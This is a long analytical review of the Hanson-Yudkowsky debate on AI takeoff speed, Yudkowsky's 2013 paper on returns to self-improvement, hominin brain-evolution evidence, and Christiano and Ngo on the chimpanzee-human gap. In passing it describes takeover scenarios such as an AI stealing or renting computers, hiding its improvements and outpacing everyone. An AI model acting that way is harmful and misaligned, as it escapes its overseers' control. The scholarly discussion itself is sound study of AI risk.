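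This is a fair defence against Hanson's test, but it leaves the theory without a test. Yudkowsky suggested measuring how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but he had no such measurements. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to an optimiser to bring a great acceleration if past changes had no clear connection with accelerations. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a rough fit because he was making only a rough prediction. That answer is reasonable if the prediction is only that progress will speed up, but harder to accept if it is that the speed-up will take weeks and happen in one place.

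### Analogies, abstractions and causes

This disagreement stemmed from a deeper one about how to forecast something new. Yudkowsky's favourite example was Moore's law, which human engineers, thinking at human speed, had kept going for decades. He was happy to extend the trend by a few years, but if the engineers were machines that thought a million times faster, he would be astonished to see chips improve at the old pace. He argued that a trend is only as reliable as its causes, and that when those change, the best anyone can do is reason about the new ones and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

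In a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the contrast between shallow trends and deep causes. Every way of thinking about a thing leaves something out, and what we can safely leave out depends on our purpose. We can ignore a hammer's colour when working out how hard it hits, but not when hanging it on the wall as decoration. Hanson claimed that economists who study growth and innovation already had suitable simplifications, which thousands of researchers had checked against data for decades. He later said people should test new theories on familiar cases, where mistakes are easy to catch, before relying on them for the distant future.

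In his reply, "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky focused on how people choose their categories. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the deaths of other people who drank it. We could also predict it from how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Hanson had put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category because each brought, or might bring, a sudden acceleration in growth. Yudkowsky thought that choosing this category came very close to assuming the conclusion.

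But Yudkowsky had chosen a category too, since he said he would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only to the dawn of life. He treated the origin of human intelligence as another break that no earlier trend could have predicted. In "What Core Argument?", written near the end of the debate, Hanson asked why anyone should accept those comparisons over the ones economists would choose. Yudkowsky claimed to use the origin of life only to judge how big an event to expect, not to extrapolate from it, but even that requires a reason to put AI in the same class. That reason has to come from the claim that AI would close the loop by improving its own intelligence, because counting cases can't supply it. The debate therefore returned to the question of what effect that loop would have.

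Hanson's standard, that forecasts should rely on ideas that had already proved themselves, was also harder to meet than it sounds. Yudkowsky asked him how an observer before humans existed could have forecast our arrival that way, and Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Hanson's own economic model of machine intelligence treated AI as an ever cheaper supply of workers. Yudkowsky objected that it ignored minds that think faster than ours, and that a hundred times as many researchers do not achieve what the same researchers would in a hundred times as long. Hanson explained that simple growth models combine the number, hours and speed of workers into one quantity of labour, and he granted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research. So even a well-tested model needed an untested assumption about how faster thinking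 affects research, which was the point in dispute.

None of this makes causal stories reliable. Hanson compared Yudkowsky to an entrepreneur who has studied many models of customer demand and found that nearly all of them predict either very slow or explosive growth. Because explosive growth would bring in billions, the entrepreneur asks for a million dollars. Investors should refuse, because very few million-dollar investments return billions, and the number of models that predict explosive growth is weak evidence of how often it happens.

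### What the argument rests on

Yudkowsky argued in much this way. He thought that an AI working on itself would either stall almost at once or shoot upwards, and that steady progress would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". This is too strong as a mathematical claim. If r is ½ in the equation from the first section, then dA/dt = √A. With time in years and A starting at 1, capability after t years is (1 + t/2)², which is 36 after ten years and 676 after fifty. The system neither stalls nor explodes, and many other values of r below 1 also give long, steady growth.

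His point about timescales holds up better. A two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. It would be a coincidence if a process running at computer speed unfolded over a period that suits human institutions. But AI research also involves waiting for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips, and faster thinking only partly shortens those delays.

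Whether the loop stalls therefore depends on the returns, and Yudkowsky relied on evolution for his argument about them. Some people suspected that each further gain in intelligence would take exponentially more work. He replied that natural selection had reached human brains without slowing down, under about the same selection pressure throughout. His 2013 paper develops this argument at greater length. He also pointed out that if a slightly smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, that less intelligent species would be having the debate instead. Humans are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, which leaves plenty of room for greater intelligence.

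Hanson wrote that he had "yet to comprehend" how a comparison of chimpanzee and human brains ruled out diminishing returns. He accepted that natural selection is a clumsy designer and has probably missed large improvements. But someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car, and he saw no evidence that an AI would find one powerful improvement after another. He estimated that an AI would have to double its capability more than sixty times to go from unimportance to world domination. Twenty insights that each doubled it would multiply it by only a million. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that all this growth would happen in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that that pace sounded right only for the last stage. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold would let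 it develop advanced nanotechnology, with further large gains to follow.

Evolution plays three parts in Yudkowsky's case. Sometimes it is only an illustration. In one post, a dialogue set in the distant past, a believer tells a sceptic that brains will one day design complex machines in centuries rather than millions of years, and the sceptic finds this ridiculous. The dialogue shows that a sensible-sounding extrapolation can fail, but it gives no reason to think that extrapolations about AI will fail too. Sometimes evolution is an analogy. Yudkowsky thought that the gap between humans and chimpanzees hinted at a threshold beyond which general intelligence suddenly becomes far more powerful. He called this "only a light suggestion", because a few million years leave time for many separate changes, and he allowed that it might not apply to machines. Only his argument about returns uses evolution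 as data for a causal model.

If we remove all three, Yudkowsky can still argue that an AI could rewrite itself, think quickly, take over additional computers and keep its improvements to itself, which is enough to make a local explosion possible. To predict its pace, he needs evidence about the returns on redesigning minds. The history of science and technology, which accelerated while human brains stayed the same, only shows the returns on adding knowledge to a fixed kind of mind. Evolution was his only evidence about a process that had redesigned minds all the way up to human intelligence. Without it, we should be a good deal less confident in a very steep takeoff, but the argument that a takeoff would be local hardly changes. Removing evolution weakens Hanson's forecast less, because farming and industry spread through culture and he can measure their effects without knowing how the brain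 evolved.

Yudkowsky's argument about goals in this debate doesn't depend on evolution. He feared that most goals an AI might have would be disastrous for humans, and that developers who trained an AI on pictures of smiling people might get one that fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. While explaining why people honour their agreements, he remarked that organisms carry out inherited habits instead of working out how to spread their genes. Arguments that use evolution to predict an AI's goals start from this premise, but he drew no conclusion from it about how training would shape those goals.

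### How the predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and the wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a 2014 post by Hanson. Neither man has given up his position. Yudkowsky has since admitted that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" during the 2010s than he had described to Hanson.

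That counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favor, since Hanson had expected even slower progress. In 2008 Hanson deferred to the many senior researchers who thought success was decades away, and he guessed that engineers would copy human brains into computers before anyone programmed an AI directly. But the way AI progressed fits Yudkowsky's views less well. He had mocked the hope of reaching AI by using enormous resources without understanding intelligence, and developers got a long way by training larger networks on more data. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong discussion of whose predictions did better, one commenter identifies the importance of computing power as the surprise for Yudkowsky's view.

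Yudkowsky had also described a future in which programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own design. He thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him. The language models of the early 2020s developed in much this way. Their progress is weaker evidence about the closed loop, because human researchers still did most of the work of improving them. On that question, Yudkowsky said his theory ruled out an AI that passes the level of a very smart human and keeps improving smoothly without ever gaining insight into its own workings.

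## Yudkowsky's 2013 paper: human evolution as evidence about returns on intelligence

In 2008 Hanson did not understand how comparing human and chimpanzee brains could rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) set out the reasoning in full. The paper is about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. An AI might do this by acquiring more computers, running faster or finding better algorithms. Yudkowsky asks how fast an AI could grow if it tried to improve as quickly as possible, leaving aside whether governments might step in.

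### The multiplication factor k

The paper develops Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison between self-improvement and a nuclear reaction. He now uses k, the multiplication factor of a reactor, for the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. He adds that the speed of a reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In the reactor of 1942, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, by fragments of atoms that had already split. Without them k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they were released. With them k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if k had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons.

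For AI, the equivalent of a late neutron is an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could improve a great deal without such delays, by rewriting its software and by renting or stealing existing computers. He uses the reactor to separate three forecasts, each with its own supporting evidence, rather than as evidence that AI will behave this way.

| Scenario | Value of k | Evidence for it | What happens |
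|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain | Self-improvement peters out |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially | The economy comes to double every month to every year |
| Explosion | Well above 1, with short delays | Hominin evolution, and human progress without better brains | One AI quickly leaves everyone behind |

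In the fizzle scenario, a mind that puts in work w gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the next one to 6.915, and further rounds leave the figure unchanged to three decimal places. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one copy. Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that it fairly described his view.

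From the start, the explosion scenario relies on evidence from human evolution. Yudkowsky observes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, to *Homo erectus*. He also repeats his 2008 point that human inventions left the brain unchanged, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself further and so should improve much faster than human civilisation has.

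### What evolution is doing in the paper

After describing how such an explosion might unfold, Yudkowsky asks, "But why believe that?" His first answer is that the evolution of hominin intelligence shows no sign of diminishing returns. He reasons that if a process as clumsy as natural selection kept making worthwhile improvements to brains, researchers who improve their own intelligence should make explosive progress. He then turns to Moore's law and the weaknesses of human reasoning. He calls the whole passage a rough summary of the "core idea" behind his belief that the returns are large.

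Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky returns to the same evidence, writing that we should expect an explosion "given that natural selection didn't seem to run into hardware or software barriers" on the way to humans. The paper relies more heavily on evolution than any other text discussed so far.

Yudkowsky lists a dozen facts about growth, including the progress of chess programs, the cost of developing computer chips, the output of scientific papers and the size of hominin brains. Some of these curves are exponential and others are not. He warns against picking the curve that looks most like AI, the issue in the 2008 quarrel over reference classes, and proposes looking for a causal model that fits them all. Evolution therefore serves as a constraint on the model rather than as an ordinary analogy. Anyone who believes that each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more work than the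 last has to explain how natural selection could have produced human brains.

### Did each gain take longer than the last?

The simplest version of the argument compares how long two steps in human evolution took. Yudkowsky allows about 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If improvements had been getting ten times harder, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

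Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that these are just three named fossils. Nobody has shown that the two steps between them were equally large gains in intelligence, so the intervals alone prove nothing. He replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes suggest progress was linear or somewhat faster than linear, but he says this impression is hard to quantify. The paper therefore adds two arguments that don't depend on choosing the right fossils.

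### Why expensive brains kept growing

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or other organs. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should add about as much to an animal's fitness in one organ as in another. If it added more in one organ, natural selection would favour animals that sent more energy there.

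Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy. If more thinking brings little benefit, selection should favour keeping the saved energy, and brains should shrink. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total. When Yudkowsky announced the paper on LessWrong, he gave this interpretation of brain growth as an example of its new ideas.

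A small model shows how much the argument can prove. Let b be the size of the brain and q the quality of its algorithms, so that the amount of thinking is qb, and let each unit of brain cost one unit of fitness. Suppose the benefit of thinking is 2√(qb), which means that each extra bit of thinking is worth less than the one before. The best brain size is the one that maximises

2√(qb) − b

and that happens when b equals q. Doubling the quality of the algorithms therefore doubles the size of the brain, even though returns are diminishing. If the benefit is ln(qb) instead, the best size is always 1, however good the algorithms are. If returns diminish faster than that, better algorithms make the brain smaller.

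So if better algorithms caused the growth, they did so while the returns on thinking were better than logarithmic. This is evidence against the fizzle scenario, which assumes logarithmic returns, but it doesn't show that returns were constant or rising. Yudkowsky recognises that the argument provides very little quantitative information. It also conflates two returns, the extra intelligence from a bigger brain and the extra offspring from that intelligence, and only the first is relevant to AI. His modest conclusion about hardware is well supported. Large gains in intelligence do not always need exponentially more hardware, since human intelligence didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

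The argument is weaker if something other than better algorithms made brains grow. A richer diet could have made it easier to supply a large brain with energy. Large brains could also have been a by-product of selection for fertility, as in the mathematical model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) describe in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. In the model, each female divides her energy between growing her brain, her ovarian follicles and the rest of her body. The brain learns skills, which bring in more energy. Her fertility depends only on her follicles, and survival is the same for everyone, so natural selection does not directly favour a large brain. Brains can still expand because their growth is linked to the growth of the follicles during development. The model reproduces many features of the evolution and development of six hominin species.

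Intelligence is still useful in this model because skills help feed the body. But additional skill brings diminishing returns in every version of the model, strongly in some and weakly in others. Brain expansion alone is therefore not enough to show that returns did not diminish.

### The arithmetic of a useful mutation

Yudkowsky's other argument comes from population genetics. Most new mutations disappear by chance, including helpful ones. If a mutation gives its bearers an average of 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, it has a probability of about 2s of eventually spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about

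2 ln(N)/s generations

where N is the size of the population. Take a mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000. Its chance of success is 2 × 0.03, or 6 per cent. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so it takes 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 22,000 years.

If the advantage falls to 0.3 per cent, the chance of success falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or 220,000 years. With the same supply of new mutations, only a tenth as many succeed, and each success adds a tenth as much fitness, so fitness improves a hundred times more slowly and evolution more or less stops.

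Mutations that each do almost no good rarely spread, so while hominin brains were evolving quickly, some changes to them must have been well worth having. A sceptic therefore can't reconcile rapid brain evolution with sharply diminishing returns by saying that natural selection kept improving the brain through mutations that were each almost useless.

But s measures offspring, not intelligence. A tiny gain in cleverness might bring a large gain in offspring if, for instance, everyone wanted to mate with the cleverest person available. Yudkowsky raises this possibility and accepts that it would weaken the evidence, since an AI working on a scientific problem gains no such advantage from being slightly better than its rivals. Ordinary competition could have a similar effect. If people survive by outwitting one another, being a little cleverer than the neighbours may stay valuable however hard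 each further gain becomes. The formulas give a lower bound on the fitness returns, but inferring the cognitive returns from it requires a separate argument.

### Folding in the curve

The argument so far covers only natural selection, which improved brains from outside. Hominins did not use their growing intelligence to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the difficulty of each improvement stayed the same but each improved mind made the next improvement. He calls this "folding in" the curve.

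The paper describes the idea in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let C be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and let its intelligence be I = Cᵃ, where a measures how well the returns hold up. Natural selection supplies effort at a roughly constant rate, so intelligence grows in proportion to tᵃ. Once the mind supplies its own effort in proportion to its intelligence, the equation becomes

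dC/dt = Cᵃ

and the outcome depends on a. (In each row, C starts at 1, and the units of time are arbitrary.)

| Returns | a | Intelligence with constant outside effort | Intelligence after folding in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | ½ | Grows ever more slowly | 1 + t/2, a steady climb |
| Linear | 1 | Grows steadily | eᵗ, exponential growth |
| Faster than linear | 1½ | Grows ever faster | Infinite at t = 2 |

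Folding in speeds up growth in every row, but when a is ½ it only turns a slowing climb into a steady one. An explosion needs returns that are at least linear, and doubling times that keep shrinking need returns that are better than linear. The claim that hominin evolution looked linear or somewhat faster matters so much because it supplies the value of a.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to lower that value. Hominins probably came to depend more on intelligence over time, so selection on brains probably grew stronger. Some of the apparent acceleration would then have come from stronger selection, not from better returns on the same amount of selection. He concludes that returns may have been strictly linear. In the table, linear returns lead to exponential growth. That could still be extremely fast if the AI doubled its intelligence every few days, but the evidence from evolution doesn't provide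 the doubling time. Growth would be faster than in the table if a mind with twice the intelligence does more than twice as much useful research, and slower if the AI has to wait for experiments.

Yudkowsky relies less on evolution when he asks how capable an AI must be to start an explosion. Good had imagined it starting with a machine far better than people at everything. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced humans without being able to plan or understand anything, so the designer of a mind need not be cleverer than the mind it designs. Natural selection worked through a huge number of trials, perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before humans appeared. An AI might succeed with more insight than natural selection and more attempts than human researchers can make. Yudkowsky's median guess was that starting an explosion would take an AI much more capable than an improved genetic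 algorithm but considerably less capable than a fast machine version of von Neumann.

### Objections in the paper

Some of the most serious objections to the argument appear in the paper itself. One is that selection on brains may have grown a thousand times stronger. In that case, the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus* would represent a huge amount of selection, and returns could have fallen steeply without anyone being able to tell from the dates.

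Yudkowsky replies that evolution can't make a complicated mechanism quickly, however strong the selection. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. Six million years contain about 240,000 generations, enough for about 270 mutations of the kind in the worked example to spread one after another, though many others could spread at the same time. He also notes that a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with adjustments, whereas thousands of times as much selection might have produced something mostly new. And if selection was that strong, the difference between human and chimpanzee minds must be very large, because mutations with weak effects would not have spread.

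Recent measurements suggest that selection was stronger in our lineage, but not on that scale. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* (2025) reports that human skulls changed about twice as much as a model without selection predicts. Skull shape is only indirect evidence about the brain, so this result isn't conclusive.

Another of Yudkowsky's replies is less convincing. He says that if returns on intelligence diminished, rival species should have caught up with the leader, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. Chimpanzees didn't catch up, but Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago. Our species had a close competitor for most of its history, and we lack one today partly because that competitor went extinct.

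A different objection concerns gains that can happen only once. Humans can talk and write, so they build on one another's discoveries, and there are far more of them than there are chimpanzees. The Moon landing is therefore no measure of a single brain. If most of the human advantage came from crossing the threshold into language, an AI that starts out with language can't cross it again. (Soares and Pope later argued at length about whether culture caused the human jump.)

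Yudkowsky considers arguments on both sides. He suggests that humans may be barely over the threshold, since we can't copy skills directly from one brain to another as machines could. But the first step may have been worth more than all the later ones. In his example, a thousand beings who pass on 1 per cent of what they learn might outperform a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand who pass on everything might still do worse than a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent. However, the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after writing, which is odd if the benefits of communication arrived all at once. He concludes that he can believe humans crossed important thresholds, but not that none are left.

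That belief is reasonable, but it no longer rests on the fossil record. Yudkowsky's thresholds, such as an AI being able to rewrite its own code or expand onto new hardware, come from thinking about computers. The objection does weaken the evidence from evolution, because we can't tell how much of human success came from better brains, but his answer to the objection doesn't depend on that evidence.

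The remaining objection is that what was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky treats the difficulty for natural selection as an upper limit on the difficulty for engineers. Engineers can imagine a whole design before building any of it, which is why they use wheels everywhere, while evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times. He also accepts Shulman and Bostrom's finding that the path from apes to humans was probably too short to include a hard step. So he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, since humans and chimpanzees share most of the brain's structure.

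Yudkowsky admits that an upper limit doesn't determine the shape of the curve beneath it. Engineers might find the early stages vastly easier than evolution did and the late stages only slightly easier, in which case progress would slow down near the human level. He considers this unlikely because nothing we have observed points to it, but says that if it happened, he would explain it by supposing that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. Large language models have developed in roughly that way. They could write fluent essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word, and they never resembled an early human. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a poor guide to which ones engineers will find hard.

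### What the skulls show

The fossil evidence has improved since 2013, and it largely supports Yudkowsky's claim that brain growth didn't slow down. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives *Australopithecus* a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025), skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, which many researchers class as early *Homo erectus*, held between 550 and 775 cubic centimetres, and ours hold about 1,350. Brain volume therefore rose by about half over the longer of Yudkowsky's two intervals and doubled over the shorter one.

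More careful studies also find acceleration. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 hominin skulls. To account for uncertainty, they repeated every analysis a thousand times with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. They found that brains grew gradually relative to body size within individual species, and that they grew faster in more recent species than in early ones. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also finds that accelerating growth fits the data better than a constant trend.

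Yudkowsky's assumption of steady selection pressure has less support. Püschel and colleagues conclude that no single constant pressure drove the growth in brain size and that the strength of selection differed between species. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined 233 skulls from fourteen earlier studies and found that growth stopped and started.

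| Years before present | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Roughly constant |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growing |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Roughly constant |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Growing |
| Since about 10,000 | Slightly smaller |

On this account, nearly all the growth took place in about 1.2 million of the last 3.2 million years. During the long pauses, selection seems mostly to have kept brains the same size. This is a problem for the Jevons reasoning, by which the pauses would mean that the benefits of bigger brains often didn't outweigh the drawbacks. It is also a problem for using elapsed time to measure selection pressure for larger brains. But the pauses don't show that improvement was getting harder, since growth resumed after each of the first two. If selection favored larger brains less than half the time, a given amount of that selection produced more growth than the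 dates suggest.

The pattern partly depends on how researchers group the fossils. Gingerich used periods of 100,000 years because the dates are about that precise. He could not distinguish the phases of growth from random drift using 50,000-year periods, or the pauses from drift using 200,000-year periods. A single line through all the skulls shows brains growing by about 52 per cent every million years. That rate is steady in percentage terms but accelerating in cubic centimetres, so whether growth was "faster than linear" depends on the scale. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, still relies on Gingerich's four phases. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) also describes repeated pauses within a fourfold expansion over some seven million years, but considers the record too uneven for growth within species to explain, which is the opposite of what Püschel and colleagues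 conclude.

A larger problem is that skulls show how large brains were but not how well they worked, and size is closer to an input than to an output. If brain growth accelerated, the reason could be that each increase in size added more intelligence than the last, or that each further gain in intelligence required a larger increase in size. Volume is also an unreliable guide to what a hominin could do. *Homo floresiensis*, with a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres, made sophisticated tools less than 100,000 years ago.

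*The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) estimated the general cognitive ability of 68 extinct primates and found the largest rise within the last ten million years. The estimates come from brain volume, using its relationship with ability in living species, so they can't show whether the returns on a larger brain rose or fell. The evidence that returns didn't fall comes mainly from the arithmetic of mutations and from the large difference between humans and other apes. Both have the weaknesses already described, because the arithmetic counts offspring and the difference includes the effects of language.

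### Removing evolution from the argument

Yudkowsky has several other reasons to expect an explosion. Psychologists have found that people reason badly in many ways, and most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. Our brains evolved for life on the savanna, not for designing algorithms. That last point is itself about evolution, but the experimental findings don't depend on it. These limits are good evidence that minds better than ours are possible. They don't show how much work it would take to build such minds, or whether the work would get harder along the way.

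Machines can also think quickly, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. In the 2013 paper he adds that they could physically run a million times faster than the brain, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds. But faster thinking would do little for astronomers who are waiting to use a telescope. He answers that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that research is usually limited by thinking, and that an AI could find quick ways to act on the world by solving problems such as predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without leading to the molecular factories he imagined, although AlphaFold is a specialised program, not the general AI he had in mind. He doesn't expect hardware speed to be the main cause of an intelligence explosion.

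Yudkowsky's remaining points are about how inefficiently people work together. He says the number of scientists has risen enormously, but real progress has not sped up to match. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move, though he had been reading their online discussions, which Yudkowsky admits substantially weakens the example. Machines could avoid much of this waste. An AI could copy a skill in moments, while every human scientist needs decades of education. A modest project might therefore outdo the research effort of a whole civilisation.

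The point about copying is strong and does not depend on evolution. The point about science could support the other side. If thousands of extra scientists add little because the remaining problems are harder, as Thorstad argues, machines will face those problems too. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions, but he says that the sociology of science is not his field.

The paper's best direct evidence about returns outside biology comes from chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of the listed computing power, reached 3,202. That rating gap amounts to an advantage of roughly eighteen to one, and it came from better software. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's contribution, because the figure for Deep Blue's computing power leaves out its hundreds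 of purpose-built chess chips. It also measures only what human programmers achieved at one narrow task, and improving a chess program does not improve anyone's ability to program.

These reasons support a good part of the conclusion without relying on evolution. Minds much better than ours are possible, machines could copy themselves and think fast, and clever software can replace a great deal of hardware. There is also no obvious reason why improvement should suddenly become difficult at exactly the human level. An AI that could do research as well as people would probably speed up the development of AI considerably. But these reasons don't determine the value of a or k. If returns diminished steeply, AI with all these advantages would still improve in a burst and then slow down. Yudkowsky's main evidence against such steeply diminishing returns is that natural selection kept improving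 hominin brains.

Yudkowsky says he would trust his reasoning less if it did not have a simpler version, "Smart minds build even smarter minds." That version doesn't rely on evolution, so evolution isn't logically necessary to his case. But it is essentially Good's argument, and it doesn't establish whether each improvement is large enough to produce the next. Without the evidence from evolution, an explosion is still a serious possibility, but Yudkowsky loses most of his support for predicting one so confidently.

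Yudkowsky barely uses evolution in the paper to argue about an AI's goals. When he briefly summarizes the case for worrying about them, he makes the same two claims Bostrom makes in his book, and adds that human values are too complicated to express in a simple instruction. None of these claims depends on how humans acquired their values. Yudkowsky also insists that a very fast takeoff would not necessarily be bad, since the outcome would depend on whether the AI's designers had succeeded in giving it good goals.

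## Christiano and Ngo on the gap between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper used human evolution to estimate how much intelligence a given amount of improvement yields. Others draw a simpler lesson from the same history. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the usual evidence for discontinuous progress in AI is that our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, yet within a geologically short time their descendants developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. If a few million years of small biological changes made that much difference, a modest change to an AI might also make it suddenly far more capable.

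The best-known reply comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI first. That version would already transform the world. He therefore expects a series of increasingly powerful systems, with no enormous leap between one and the next. Chimpanzees are an awkward case for this argument because their brains resemble slightly worse versions of ours, but their technology is far less advanced.

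### What natural selection favoured

Christiano thinks chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly ever favoured the ones that were good at it. Making complicated tools, doing science and building on others' discoveries have little to do with what a chimpanzee needs to survive. Simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at these things, even though natural selection did not favour such changes for millions of years. Once our ancestors' way of life changed and these skills became useful, selection could improve them quickly.

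He also explains why natural selection would not favour something so valuable. Selection favours traits that help an animal now, regardless of what its distant descendants will need. It also acts mostly on individuals. A group with a large store of shared knowledge may take over a continent, but an individual who passes knowledge on to the next generation gains almost nothing from doing so.

On this account, our ancestors may have improved steadily at leaving offspring, which selection favors, while their technological ability increased suddenly. Christiano points out that human technology also changes abruptly in features that nobody is trying to improve. He expects the usefulness of AI systems to rise fairly smoothly because developers will try to make them useful at every stage.

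In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a hostile running commentary on the essay, then argued about it with Christiano online. Yudkowsky objected that a small biological change had enormous effects, whatever selection had been favouring. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to the life of an ape, and the resulting species could learn to build nuclear power plants, which none of its ancestors had needed to do. He concluded that small changes with such wide effects must be possible. He also complained that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and had then gone back to treating smooth progress as the default.

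Yudkowsky has a point, because a change in selection pressure explains why the step came late but doesn't make it less abrupt. AI progress could still be smooth, though, because developers who want general ability will look for it from the beginning. Christiano expected them to accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so they might find the crucial change while their systems were still weak in other ways. Yudkowsky thought this very plausible but doubted that it would give people much more time, since a company could give the first truly general system a hundred times more computing power once it saw the result.

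### Could developers overlook something too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. To test the first claim, Ngo asks whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and he puts the chance that they would at 50 per cent. He sees only a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

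Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack cultural skills like language, imitation and teaching. He estimates the probability that each of three explanations is the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills do little for animals that lack human-level abilities in other areas | 40% | A jump |
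| Natural selection did not directly favour them | 45% | Smoother progress |
| They are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | A jump |

Christiano's argument depends on the claim that natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Ngo finds some support for this claim, since a language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, speakers may lie, and listeners may give nothing in return. But altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. Ngo finds it hard to believe that early culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees than altruism and yet failed to appear.

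The copying of skills best illustrates Ngo's case for a jump. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a chain of copying lasts ten attempts on average, counting the one that fails. At 95 per cent it lasts twenty, and at 99 per cent a hundred. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly useful, whatever selection had favoured before. If AI abilities depend on one another in the same way, deliberate effort may not smooth out the jump. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on may still rise gradually. Ngo accepted that this was a good point.

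Even if evolution did neglect something simple, AI developers might do the same, and then Christiano's reply would fail. Ngo's example is neural networks, which mainstream AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Nearly all leading AI systems now use neural networks. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted how much cultural learning could do for chimpanzees without having seen it first.

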